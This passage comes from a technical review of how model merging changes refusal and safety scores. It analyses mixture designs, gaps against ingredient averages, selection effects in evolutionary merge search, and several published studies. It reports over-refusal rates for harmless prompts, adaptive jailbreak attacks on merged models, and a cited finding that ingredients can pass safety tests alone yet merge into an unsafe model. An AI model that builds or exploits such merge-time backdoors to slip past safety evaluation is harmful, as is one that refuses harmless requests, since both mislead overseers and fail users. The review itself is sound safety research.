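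When there are only a few test merges, it matters a lot which mixes are tested. An ordinary quadratic fitted to 36 random mixes of all eight Gemma experts mispredicted the overall score of other such mixes by 34 points on average. A standard correction for unstable fits reduced the error to 2.9 points, still worse than the 1.9 from Scheffé's design. With 60 random mixes, the error fell to 1.6. NIST advises adding some mixes of all the ingredients to Scheffé's design if the aim is to predict such mixes. For refusal on Gemma, this would have exposed the errors early.

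### Mixes chosen for their scores

Jeong and colleagues compared their method with an evolutionary search, which proposes ten sets of weights at a time, tests the resulting merges and moves towards the better ones. After testing 200 merges, the search kept the one with the best average score on the five tests used for selection. The table gives refusal rates for the chosen merges, with the search results averaged over three runs.

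| Base model and test | Safest ingredient | Equal merge | Mix chosen by the quadratic | Mix chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HarmBench | 75.6 | 43.8 | 84.4 | 94.3 |
| Gemma, WildGuardTest | 65.7 | 38.3 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 71.6 | 21.9 | 81.2 | 90.8 |
| Llama, WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 25.5 | 75.2 | 52.7 |

On HarmBench, which was used in selecting the merges, the searched merges refused about 19 points more than the safest ingredient on both base models. On WildGuardTest, they refused less than the safest ingredient, by 9 points on Gemma and 26 on Llama. Llama's official chat model refused a larger share of prompts on WildGuardTest than on HarmBench, so WildGuardTest isn't simply harder. Much of the gain was therefore specific to HarmBench. Anyone who saw only the HarmBench scores would conclude that merging had produced a safer model than any of its ingredients.

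The mixes chosen by the quadratic also refused more than every ingredient on HarmBench, but less than the safest ingredient on WildGuardTest. These mixes were true averages, and their gaps on WildGuardTest shrank to about +7 for Gemma and +6 for Llama.

The searched merges were not averages, because the search could give each expert any weight from 0 to 1, and on Llama the chosen weights added up to between 2.5 and 2.8. Such a merge applies far more fine-tuning in total than any average of the experts, and the gap has no natural definition for it. Scheffé's formula doesn't provide one either because, as Draper and Pukelsheim point out, its terms don't all grow at the same rate when the total amount changes. Doubling every weight doubles the part from single ingredients and quadruples the part from pairs.

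To isolate the effect of scale, Jeong and colleagues multiplied all the weights in their chosen mixes by up to 3.5, keeping the proportions fixed. On Gemma, HarmBench refusals rose from 84% to 98%, while the maths score fell from 72 to 19. On Llama, doubling the weights reduced the coding score from 57 to 0.4, but refusals stayed between 73% and 82% at every scale. So a merge can lose nearly all of a skill and still look safe on a test of harmful requests.

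### Over-refusal in the chosen merges

Both safety tests contain only harmful requests, so Jeong and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, by giving 940 harmless prompts from WildGuardTest to the final merges of eleven methods, among them variants of their own and of the search. They combined the two refusal rates into a balanced score, which counts a refused harmless request as heavily as an answered harmful one:

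balanced score = (harmful refused + 100 − harmless refused) / 2

On Gemma, the mix chosen by the quadratic refused 5.6% of harmless prompts and the searched mixes refused 4.4%. On Llama, the quadratic's mix refused 16.3%, the highest rate of the eleven methods, while the searched mixes refused 3.3%. The quadratic's mix refused 11.5% of plain harmless prompts and 21.5% of those written to look suspicious. It still had the higher balanced score, 79.6 against 74.6, because it refused many more of the harmful prompts. A developer whose users rarely ask for anything harmful might reasonably prefer the searched mixes.

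Only one method on Gemma, fitting a quadratic to random mixes, produced merges that refused more harmful WildGuardTest prompts on average than the safest ingredient. Its three merges refused an average of 66.6% of the harmful prompts, against 65.7% for the ingredient. They also refused 19.3% of the harmless ones, more than any other method's merges on Gemma, though the three runs varied widely. Choudhary and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones when they compared merging methods.

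The harmless prompts were run only on merges that some method had chosen, not on the individual experts or the equal merge. The gap in over-refusal is therefore unknown, as is whether Gemma's positive safety gaps reflect better judgement. Running these prompts on nine more models per base would settle this.

### When to test more points

For one planned merge with fixed weights, the quickest way to find the gap is to test the merge and each of its ingredients. With eight ingredients this takes nine tests, and the result doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Scheffé's design takes 36 tests, but it is worth running when the weights are still undecided or the developer wants to know which pairs cause a gap. Jeong and colleagues ran all 36 on one H100 graphics processor in about five hours for Gemma and four for Llama.

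A cubic fit adds a term proportional to λᵢλⱼ(λᵢ − λⱼ) for each pair of ingredients and a term proportional to λᵢλⱼλₖ for each set of three. The first term is zero at the midpoint and makes the curve lopsided. It plays the same role as skew in the expansion around the merged model, so it matters most for uneven mixes. Fitting this term requires testing merges one third and two thirds of the way along the line between each pair, instead of at the midpoint.

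The two Gemma instruction experts show why this might be necessary. With β = 109.4, the quadratic predicts that refusals peak at 78% when Instruction B has a share of about 0.78, although Instruction B alone refuses only 72.5%. Refusals might rise above those of both ingredients, or they might level off near 72%. The three scores used to fit the quadratic are consistent with both possibilities. Testing a merge with a two-thirds share of Instruction B would help to decide between them, since the quadratic predicts 76.7% there.

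A full cubic for all eight experts takes 120 test merges. Jeong and colleagues tried it and found that it helped little in choosing a mix. The chosen mix's overall score rose by less than half a point on the benchmarks used for selection, and on the held-back benchmarks it fell by 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.0 for Llama. They don't report whether the cubic predicted refusals better. Scheffé's "special cubic" is a compromise that leaves out the lopsided terms, so it needs fewer test merges. For three ingredients it needs only one more than the quadratic, the equal merge of all three.

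Neither curve can follow a step, such as the edge of a safety basin. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes merging a misaligned model with a strongly aligned partner trained for retrieval, where a 10% share of the partner was enough to remove the misaligned behaviour entirely. Suppose the misaligned model had behaved badly in 40% of its answers and the partner in none. A midpoint test would find 0%, and the quadratic through those three scores would predict 29% at a share of 0.1, where the true rate is zero. At a share of 0.75 it would predict −5%, which is impossible, so a sweep would be needed, as with the reasoning marker.

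A plateau causes the same problem. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, toxicity scores fell and then levelled off as the base's share grew. If the midpoint is already on the plateau, you can't tell from a test there how small a share of the base was enough to cause the fall.

Some steps come from the scoring rather than the model. If a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 and only answers below 30 count as misaligned, a gradual improvement can look sudden when many answers cross 30 together. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* checks for this by recalculating its rates from the same judge scores at many cutoffs, and its main comparison kept the same direction at all of them. The recalculation needs no new answers from any model, so it is worth doing before running a finer sweep.

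## Reading published safety results against the ingredient average

Few papers on merging report the gap between the merged model's score and the weighted average of its ingredients' scores, but readers can often calculate it from the tables. They need each ingredient's score, the merged model's score on the same test, and the mixing weights. Some papers leave out the weights. Others combine models in ways that aren't averages, so their results have no ingredient average to compare with.

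### One instruction-tuned model, two partners

Two studies each merged the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 12B with a different model and tested the result for safety on ToxiGen. The gap was far below zero with one partner and far above zero with the other.

The first study, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested merges of the base and instruction-tuned ("instruct") versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B at a range of mixing weights. Its main results used SLERP, which gave nearly the same scores as plain averaging on most of the capability tests. On ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, the Gemma base model scored 43.2 and the instruct model 86.4, while the Qwen base model scored 60.3 and the instruct model 82.8. The table gives the ingredient averages and gaps calculated from these results.

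| Share of instruct model | Gemma: ingredient average | Gemma: merged | Gemma: gap | Qwen: ingredient average | Qwen: merged | Qwen: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5 | 43.2 | −4.3 | 62.6 | 59.3 | −3.3 |
| 0.3 | 56.2 | 43.2 | −13.0 | 67.1 | 58.0 | −9.1 |
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 43.3 | −21.5 | 71.6 | 58.5 | −13.1 |
| 0.7 | 73.4 | 54.6 | −18.8 | 76.1 | 58.3 | −17.8 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 58.2 | −23.9 | 80.6 | 58.1 | −22.5 |

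Every gap is negative, and most of the loss occurs close to the instruct model. Mixing in a tenth of the base model removes about two thirds of Gemma's advantage over its base and all of Qwen's. This could be a real, abrupt change in behavior, like the edge of a safety basin, or the evaluation could have used a different format for the instruct models than for the merges, such as a chat template. Testing a merge that is 99.9% instruct model would help tell these apart, since it should behave almost exactly like the instruct model. If it still scored about 58, the formats probably differed.

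The paper describes ToxiGen as a test of generative toxicity, but the standard version in the evaluation software it used tests whether a model can tell if a given statement is hateful. The score is therefore closer to a measure of recognising hateful text than of writing it. Gemma's base model and the merges with instruct shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all scored exactly 43.2, perhaps because they gave the same answer to nearly every statement.

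In the second study, *BYOL*, the partner was a language expert. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) taught Gemma 3 the Malawian language Chichewa by training the base model on more text and then on instructions. The resulting expert was better at Chichewa but had weaker safety scores than Google's instruct model. They then averaged the two models, giving the expert a weight of 0.6 because it produced the best average performance in Chichewa and English. The safety gaps therefore can't result from selecting on safety scores.

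| Test and model size | Instruct model | Chichewa expert | Ingredient average | Merged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, 4B | 81.5 | 42.4 | 58.1 | 77.6 | +19.5 |
| ToxiGen, 12B | 86.2 | 60.6 | 70.9 | 86.5 | +15.6 |
| BBQ (social bias), 4B | 59.3 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 54.2 | +1.3 |
| BBQ (social bias), 12B | 67.4 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 70.6 | +11.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 4B (lower is safer) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 3.01 | 1.44 | −1.57 |
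| RealToxicityPrompts, 12B (lower is safer) | 0.21 | 4.26 | 2.64 | 0.85 | −1.79 |

The merged model was safer than the ingredient average in all six comparisons, and on ToxiGen it was nearly as safe as the safer ingredient or slightly safer. Merges with a Māori expert gave similar results. However, all three tests were in English. Zamir and colleagues warn that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages, and people would use these models mainly in Chichewa and Māori.

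The two studies can be compared at the same mixing weight, because the sweep also includes a merge with a 40% share of the instruct model. That merge scored 43.3 on ToxiGen, whereas the 12B Chichewa merge scored 86.5. The studies reported almost the same score for the unmerged instruct model, 86.4 and 86.2, so their tests appear comparable.

Task vectors may explain the difference. The base model's task vector is zero, so merging with it keeps only 40% of what instruction tuning changed. Part of the Chichewa expert's task vector comes from instruction tuning, and if that part points in roughly the same direction as the instruct model's task vector, the merge keeps much more of the change. Neither group tested this explanation, and different test formats could account for some of the difference. But a developer can't predict the gap from the instruct model and its share of the merge alone.

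### Is the base model a safety floor?

The same sweeps can test the "Safety Floor" claim in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, that no merge with the base is less safe than the base. Write B(t) for the safety score when the instruct model's share is t, with higher scores safer. The claim is then that

B(t) ≥ B(0) for every t between 0 and 1

The ingredient average is B(0) + t[B(1) − B(0)], so the same condition in terms of the gap is

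gap(t) ≥ −t[B(1) − B(0)]

The merged model may therefore score below the ingredient average, but only by a limited amount that shrinks to zero near the base model. As the instruct model's share grows, the score must never fall below the base model's. If the instruct model is safer, a curve that rises throughout meets this condition, as does a concave curve, but a convex one may not. The threshold between refusing and complying can't cause a dip on its own, since in the logistic example the merged model's refusal rate always lies between its ingredients' rates, so a dip would have to come from the network's own curvature.

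Qwen's ToxiGen scores don't meet the condition. At a share of one half, the gap could be as low as −11.3 points without the merge falling below the base, but it was −13.1. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base. This isn't strong evidence that they were less safe, because the test has 940 statements and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The merges are also too similar for their scores to count as nine independent results. Still, these results don't support the claim that no merged model was less safe than the base.

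The condition also fails on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which lower scores are safer. Gemma's base model scored 56.2 and its instruct model 56.4, but all nine merges scored between 57.2 and 58.8. Qwen's merges also scored above both ingredients once the instruct model's share reached 0.4. At equal shares, both families scored 2.5 points above the ingredient average. The differences are small, but they fit the paper's main finding that merged models often answer knowledge questions better than either ingredient, which makes a model less safe when the knowledge is dangerous. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the Gemma base model scored 42.4%, the instruct model 39.8% and their equal merge 44.1%.

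The merges were also much better than the base at following instructions, which can add risk even at the same refusal rate. Gemma's base model followed 19% of the instructions in a standard test, while an equal merge of the base and instruct models followed 48%.

### Unknown shares and merges that aren't averages

Merging can also repair some of the damage fine-tuning does to safety. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned three aligned models on reasoning, medical conversations, coding and tool use, then averaged each result with its original model. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. They tried shares of the fine-tuned model from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that performed best on the task's validation data. Safety again played no part in the choice,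 but their results table doesn't give the chosen shares, so readers can't calculate the exact gaps from the ingredient average.

They can work out a break-even share, which is the fine-tuned share at which the ingredient average would equal the merged model's score:

break-even share = (merged − aligned) / (fine-tuned − aligned)

If the real share was larger than this, the merged model was safer than the ingredient average. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 8B on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

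| Fine-tuning task | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 46% |
| Medical conversations | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Coding | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% | 29% |
| Tool use | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 55% |

The medical merge must have been safer than the ingredient average, because the smallest share that Farn and colleagues tried was 10%. Its attack success rate was 1 to 31 points below the average, depending on the share, and 3 to 27 points below it on AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests. For the other three tasks, whether the merge was safer than the average depends on the missing share. For example, a reasoning merge in equal parts would almost exactly match the average.

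The missing shares also make it hard to compare merging methods. Merging the same medical model with SLERP gave an attack success rate of 24.3% on HEx-PHI, six times that of the plain average. A larger fine-tuned share was probably chosen for SLERP in the validation test. SLERP itself is unlikely to be the cause, since it nearly matches plain averaging for models as close as these.

MergeAlign has a different problem, because it uses known weights but doesn't average. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, started from the Llama 3 8B base and added two task vectors at full strength, one from an expert in medicine or finance and one from the aligned chat model. The merged model has the parameters

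θ₀ + τ_expert + τ_aligned = θ_expert + θ_aligned − θ₀

The weights on the three models are 1, 1 and −1. They add up to one, but the negative weight puts the merged model outside the region of averages, like the point (3, 2) in the toy example.

The merged model was about as safe as the aligned model. On BeaverTails, a set of 3,021 prompts, a classifier judged 67.8% of the medical expert model's answers safe, 99.3% of the aligned model's and 99.7% of the merged model's. On a second set of 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, the figures were 29.7%, 98.8% and 98.3%. The base model scored 22.6% on the second set, so if safety were linear in the parameters, the merged model would score 29.7 + 98.8 − 22.6, or about 106%. A score above 100% is impossible, so a linear prediction can't serve as a baseline here.

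Thakkar and colleagues also tried SLERP with fixed shares, which should be close to true averaging. The medical merge gave safe answers to 88.5% of prompts with a 70% share of the aligned model, and to 79.4% with a 30% share. These scores appear to come from the 659-prompt set, because the figure for a third SLERP variant in the same column matches that test. If so, the ingredient averages are 78.1% and 50.5%, and the merges scored about 10 and 29 points higher. The equivalent finance results aren't reliable enough for this calculation, because the paper gives two scores, 82.8% and 92.4%, for what should be the same merge.

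The method didn't work on every Qwen2.5 model. Adding the aligned task vector made a coding expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a maths expert less safe and worse at mathematics.

The largest of these studies, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), provides the least evidence about safety. It used four base models and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. These versions had overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes, unlike the separated experts in most merging research. The study tested six merging methods on 16 capability benchmarks, with 76 merges per method for each base and two to 12 ingredients per merge. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on both the base and the best ingredient, and its gains were limited.

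Their version of task arithmetic adds every task vector at full strength, so a merge of 12 models is even further from an average than MergeAlign's. They compared merges with the base and the best single ingredient, which makes sense for someone deciding whether merging is worthwhile. But they did not test refusals, so it remains unknown whether conflicts between ingredients affect refusals as they affect other abilities.

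### When refusal survives and recognition doesn't

Choudhary and colleagues merged two versions of Gemma 3 1B with different safety skills. One had learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level harmfulness scale, and the other had learned to refuse jailbreak attempts. They tried four merging methods with equal weights. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but they graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly. The table gives the gaps for the plain average, in percentage points. The last column is from a second experiment, in which they retrained the refusal model on far fewer examples.

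| Measure | Grading model | Refusal model | Ingredient average | Merged | Gap | Gap with less refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused | 0.8 | 88.0 | 44.4 | 81.1 | +36.7 | +19.9 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.0 | 26.2 | 13.1 | 19.0 | +5.9 | +2.7 |
| Prompts graded correctly | 77.0 | 0.8 | 38.9 | 12.7 | −26.2 | −28.2 |

Anyone who tested only refusals would find a gap of +37 points and conclude that the merge had worked extremely well.

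The paper's explanation is that the two task vectors had very different lengths. They were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so the two kinds of training didn't move the parameters in opposite directions. But in each layer the refusal model's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading model's, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. The refusal model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000.

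A small example shows why equal weights don't give equal influence. Suppose the refusal task vector is (4, 0) and the grading task vector is (0, 1). Their equal merge is the base plus (2, 0.5). It is equally far from both ingredients, but its displacement from the base is 14 degrees from the refusal direction and 76 degrees from the grading direction. Suppose also that the first number measures the push towards refusing a prompt, the second measures the push towards grading it, and a model does whichever is stronger. Each ingredient then does what it was trained to do, but the merged model refuses because 2 is greater than 0.5.

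Balancing the two pushes would require a weight of 0.8 for the grading model and 0.2 for the refusal model, which gives (0.8, 0.8). The total change would then be smaller than before, so both behaviours might be weak. Choudhary and colleagues used only equal weights and left rescaled task vectors for future work.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because an equal merge keeps half of each task vector, whatever its length. If each behaviour depended linearly on its own direction alone, each would lose half of what training had added. The example works because the two behaviours compete for the same reply. Refusal might also survive because its training went well past the point needed to produce a refusal, so half of the change is still enough.

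The second experiment supports only part of the explanation. Training the refusal model on 9,000 examples greatly reduced the number of large parameter changes, and the gap in refusals fell from +37 to +20 points. But the gap in grading went from −26 to −28 points, so weakening the refusal model did not help grading in the plain average. It did help in the merge that combined DARE with TIES, where grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0% and refusal of jailbreaks fell from 85.3% to 29.2%.

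The grading score may also exaggerate the loss. Guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time if the levels were equally common, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the merged model often gave no valid grade, perhaps because it refused to grade the prompt or answered in ordinary sentences. The original Gemma model scored only 0.3%, even though it presumably had some idea of which medical requests are harmful. Checking how well the merged model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones internally would show whether it had lost that knowledge or only failed to report it as a grade.

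The grading model refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks, but it didn't necessarily help with the other 99.2%, since its training had taught it to reply with a grade. Its low refusal rate pulls the ingredient average down and makes the merged model's safety gain look larger than it is.

### What a fixed set of prompts can miss

All of these safety results come from fixed prompts. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results predict how well a merged model resists an attacker who adapts to it. They added two task vectors to three aligned models. One vector came from a model trained in mathematics, and the other from a public model whose refusals someone had removed. Using four merging methods and five strengths, they produced 120 merged models.

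On fixed prompts, the effect of merging depended on the aligned model. Before merging, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 20% of 400 requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 17%. Adding the maths skill lowered these rates at every strength, to as little as 9% and 7%, while adding the model without refusals raised them to as much as 61% and 54%. Mistral 7B started at 48%, and both additions raised its rate. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the choice of ingredients mattered much more than the method.

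Ma and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of the maths skill came largely from requests for copyrighted text, which the automatic judges had marked wrongly. The main text gives ranges instead of a score for each strength, so the gap between the merged model and the average of its ingredients can't be calculated, but a scoring error like this could easily create one.

The two safest-looking families then behaved differently under attack. On a subset of 50 requests, an adaptive attack raised the success rate against Qwen's maths merges from 10–24% to 28–38%, while Llama's maths merges stayed at or below 12%. A second kind of attack succeeded on 66–76% of requests against Qwen's merges and 22–24% against Llama's. Qwen's merges had inherited their weakness from the unmerged model, against which the first attack succeeded 48% of the time. The fixed prompts hadn't revealed this weakness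 in either the merges or the unmerged model. A developer who expects attacks should therefore run them on the ingredients as well as the merged model, and calculate a separate gap for the attack results.

Testing only the ingredients isn't enough either. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone can build ingredients that pass safety tests individually but produce an unsafe model when merged.

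Average scores can also hide broken text. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three merging methods, and finds that parts of a merged model's output can degenerate even when its overall performance seems to improve. The paper gives no refusal gaps, but the problem matters for any safety test that counts only harmful answers. A classifier that looks for harmful content may well pass a reply that trails off into repeated words, and the merged model would then score as safer than its ingredients. Counting refusals, harmful answers, useful safe answers and broken text separately would prevent this.

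## When the mix is chosen by search

The covariance rule from population biology applies when an automated search chooses the mix. The search builds many candidate merges and keeps those that score best on some test. If the kept merges refuse harmful requests more or less often than the discarded ones, the search changes the refusal rate, even if nobody measured it.

### How the search works

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, proposed evolutionary search to replace the intuition that developers had relied on to choose merge settings. They used CMA-ES, an algorithm that tunes a list of numbers without needing gradients. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) uses the same algorithm to find mixing weights, in four steps:

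1. Draw a batch of candidate weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the current best guess.
2. Build the merged model for each candidate and score it.
3. Rank the candidates and move the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Adjust the width and shape of the distribution, then draw again.

Nothing in this loop trains a model, so most of the computation goes to scoring. *Model Merging* (2026) calls scoring the primary bottleneck because every candidate must answer many questions. *EvoGM* (2026) tries to reduce the number of candidates by learning where good mixing weights are likely to be. But a more efficient search is no safer if it uses the wrong score, and Song and Zheng list dependence on the quality of the score as a fundamental limitation of all these methods.

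If the candidates are plain weighted averages, the third step is itself a merge, because averaging the candidates' mixing weights gives the same model as averaging their parameters. The model at the new centre can therefore behave differently from the average of the whole batch, both because the winners may refuse more or less often than the losers and because merging the winners adds its own gap between the merged model's behaviour and the winners' average.

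Akiba and colleagues merged models by combining DARE with TIES and giving each layer its own settings, rather than taking a plain average. They also ran a second kind of search that routes text through layers taken from different models, without averaging them. Separate weights for each layer allow a much wider range of behaviour. In the two-parameter toy model, ingredient A at (3, 1) refuses 30% of harmful requests and B at (1, 2) refuses 20%. Plain averages of the two refuse between 20% and about 31%. But a search that can weight each parameter separately could take the first from A and the second from B, giving a model at (3, 2) that refuses 60%. The opposite choice gives (1, 1), which refuses 10%. In both models, A's share differs between the two parameters, so there is no ingredient average to compare either with.

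### Selecting for accuracy can change refusals

Suppose a search has four candidates with accuracies of 50%, 52%, 54% and 56%, which refuse 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of harmful requests, respectively. Even before any parameters are averaged, keeping only the two most accurate candidates raises mean accuracy from 53% to 55% and lowers the mean refusal rate from 75% to 65%.

The Price equation gives the same result. Let z be a candidate's refusal rate and w the number of places it receives in the next round, so that w is 0, 0, 2 and 2. The mean of w is 1, and

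Cov(w, z) = (2 × 70 + 2 × 60)/4 − 1 × 75 = −10

In a merge, the gap is the equation's second term, which was zero in Karev's model. If the equal merge of the two survivors refuses 68%, the gap is +3 points and the total change is −7 points. A developer who compared the merge only with its two ingredients would report a gain in safety, although the search as a whole had reduced safety.

The size of the shift depends on how strict the selection is. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) choose parents with probabilities proportional to their scores. For the four candidates, that rule lowers mean refusal by about half a point (the covariance of accuracy and refusal divided by mean accuracy, or −25/53). Keeping only the top half lowers it twenty times as much.

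Refusal rates can also shift by chance. If accuracy were unrelated to refusal, keeping two of these four candidates would be a random draw, which would typically move the mean refusal rate about six points up or down. One time in six, the draw would pick the two candidates with the lowest refusal rates. A single search that ends with a less safe model is therefore weak evidence that skill and safety conflict.

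*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides some evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a real population. It evolved adapters, small sets of parameters added to a language model, and scored them on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In the final collections, helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67. Some adapters scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.72 for helpfulness. Choosing from such a collection by helpfulness alone would usually produce a less safe adapter. But the correlation may overstate the conflict, because the algorithm favours candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective, and most of those do better on one objective and worse on another.

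### One bad model and the bunch

In an early study of safety in merged models, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general-purpose chat models with less safe specialists. They paired LLaMA 3 8B with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model, and Mistral 7B with MAmmoTH2, a science model. A third merge combined Mistral and MAmmoTH2 with WizardMath. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier, LLaMA-Guard 2, to measure the percentage of safe answers, which they call alignment.

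LLaMA scored 97.9 and OpenBioLLM 48.3, while Mistral scored 91.5 and MAmmoTH2 64.8. In the test of the three-model merge, Mistral scored 91.6, WizardMath 80.0 and MAmmoTH2 65.0.

Hammoud and colleagues merged the models with TIES, with DARE and TIES together, and, for the pairs, with SLERP. They chose the settings in three ways. A grid search tried many combinations. An evolutionary search used 1,000 questions and answers from the specialists' fields, and a second version added 1,000 unsafe questions paired with refusals. The table compares the results with the simple average of the ingredients. The ranges cover the different merging methods, and the logistic column is an estimate explained below.

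| Ingredients | Simple average | Logistic estimate | Grid search | Evolutionary search, domain data | Evolutionary search, domain and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, OpenBioLLM | 73.1 | 86.8 | 82.3–89.3 | 79.8–86.0 | 90.7–96.1 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH2 | 78.2 | 81.7 | 72.7–75.1 | 60.6–71.9 | 77.6–78.3 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH2 | 78.9 | 81.2 | 72.8–76.5 | 48.3–49.1 | 76.6–81.1 |

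The paper's subtitle doesn't describe the LLaMA merges well. OpenBioLLM gave unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts, but the grid-search merges were 9 to 16 points safer than the simple average. Merges of the Mistral pair scored 3 to 5 points below the pair's average but at least 8 points above MAmmoTH2. The subtitle fits the three-model merges much better, at least when the evolutionary search used only domain data. Those merges scored 16 or 17 points below the least safe ingredient and about 30 below the average.

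These differences from the simple average are approximate, because the results don't include the mixing weights, and TIES and DARE do more than average. Selection also affected the grid search, since Hammoud and colleagues report the merges with the highest accuracy in the specialist's field. SLERP is the closest of the three methods to plain averaging. Its grid-search merge of the LLaMA pair scored 82.3, which is above the weighted average of the ingredients' scores if LLaMA's share was less than 69%. Its merge of the Mistral pair scored 75.1, which is below the weighted average if Mistral's share was more than 39%. At equal shares, the LLaMA merge would be above the average and the Mistral merge below it.

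The study also includes LM-Cocktail, which does take a true weighted average. It gives each model a positive share based on how well that model predicts some sample answers, and the shares sum to one. With domain data alone, it scored 92.6 for the LLaMA pair, 72.5 for the Mistral pair and 62.3 for the three models. Any weighted average of the three models' scores is at least 65.0, so the three-model merge fell short of its ingredients' average whatever the shares were. But the shortfall may be only about 3 points, and each score has a standard error of more than one point.

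The logistic estimate assumes that the whole gap comes from the threshold between safe and unsafe answers. Converting LLaMA's 97.9% and OpenBioLLM's 48.3% to scores on the logistic curve gives 3.84 and −0.07. Their average is 1.89, which converts back to about 87%, within the range the grid search found. For Mistral and MAmmoTH2, the same calculation gives 82%, slightly above the simple average, but the merges scored 73% to 75%, which is below it.

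One success and one failure are too few to show how useful the estimate is. It treats all 1,733 prompts as equally difficult, which they can't have been, and it assumes equal shares. The failure could also have come from curvature in the network itself, or from the trimming and voting in TIES.

### What the search was rewarded for

The search didn't gain any skill in the three-model merges, so a trade-off between safety and skill doesn't explain their low safety scores. With TIES, the merge from the domain-data search scored 56.2% on ARC, a set of science questions, and 73.2% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The merge from the grid search scored 59.2% and 74.8%, and was 27 points safer.

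Accuracy gave the search little guidance about safety. For the LLaMA pair, every merge in the main comparison answered between 73.2% and 74.2% of biology questions correctly, but alignment scores ranged from 79.8 to 96.1.

The evolutionary search scored each merge by the probability it assigned to a set of sample answers, rather than directly by benchmark accuracy. The specialists had written both the questions and the answers, so a merge could improve its score by imitating a specialist's way of writing, including habits unrelated to biology or mathematics. The relevant term in the Price equation is therefore the covariance of safety with this score, which may be quite different from its covariance with accuracy.

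An experiment by Hammoud and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the specialist's biology questions with questions from real benchmarks but still had models write the answers. The alignment of the TIES merge rose from 79.8 to 89.7, about the same as with the grid search, and its accuracy rose slightly too. The choice of questions had caused much of that merge's loss of safety, even though neither set contained safety examples.

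The merging formula may also have contributed. In this study, TIES and DARE start from the chat model and add scaled task vectors measured from it. If the scales for two specialists were 0.7 each, the chat model's weight would be 1 − 1.4, or −0.4. The merge would then subtract part of the safest ingredient, as Ilharco and colleagues did with a toxic one. SLERP can't do this, because it stays between its two ingredients, and its results were better. Compared with the grid search, the domain-data search lowered the pairs' alignment by 9 to 12 points with TIES and DARE. With SLERP, it lowered alignment by 3 points for the Mistral pair and raised it by 4 for the LLaMA pair.

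Adding refusals to the data helped in every case. The best LLaMA merge came within two points of LLaMA with almost no change in accuracy. The Mistral pair improved by 6 to 18 points, but this only brought it back to the level of the simple average, which was still 13 points less safe than Mistral. For some ingredients, even the safest mix a search can find may be much less safe than the safest ingredient.

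The balance between the two kinds of data also mattered. Hammoud and colleagues gave the domain data 0.3 times the weight of the safety data. When they weighted the two equally, the LLaMA merge's alignment fell from 96.0 to 88.9 and its accuracy did not improve. Some of the variation probably came from chance in the search, because runs with 200, 500 and 1,000 examples of each kind scored 95.6, 93.0 and 96.0.

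All the safety prompts were harmful, so it is unknown whether the safer merges refuse harmless requests too often. A search rewarded for refusals can also overfit to one style of harmful prompt, as Jeong and colleagues' search on HarmBench did. Overfitting is less of a concern for Hammoud and colleagues' main results, because a separate model wrote the unsafe questions for the search and the test prompts came from elsewhere.

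### Merging over many generations

The searches described so far start with a few fixed ingredients and end with one model. Other systems keep a population of models, merge some of them, and use the best results as the ingredients for the next round. This is closer to biological evolution, but averaging has a drawback that most biological reproduction does not have.

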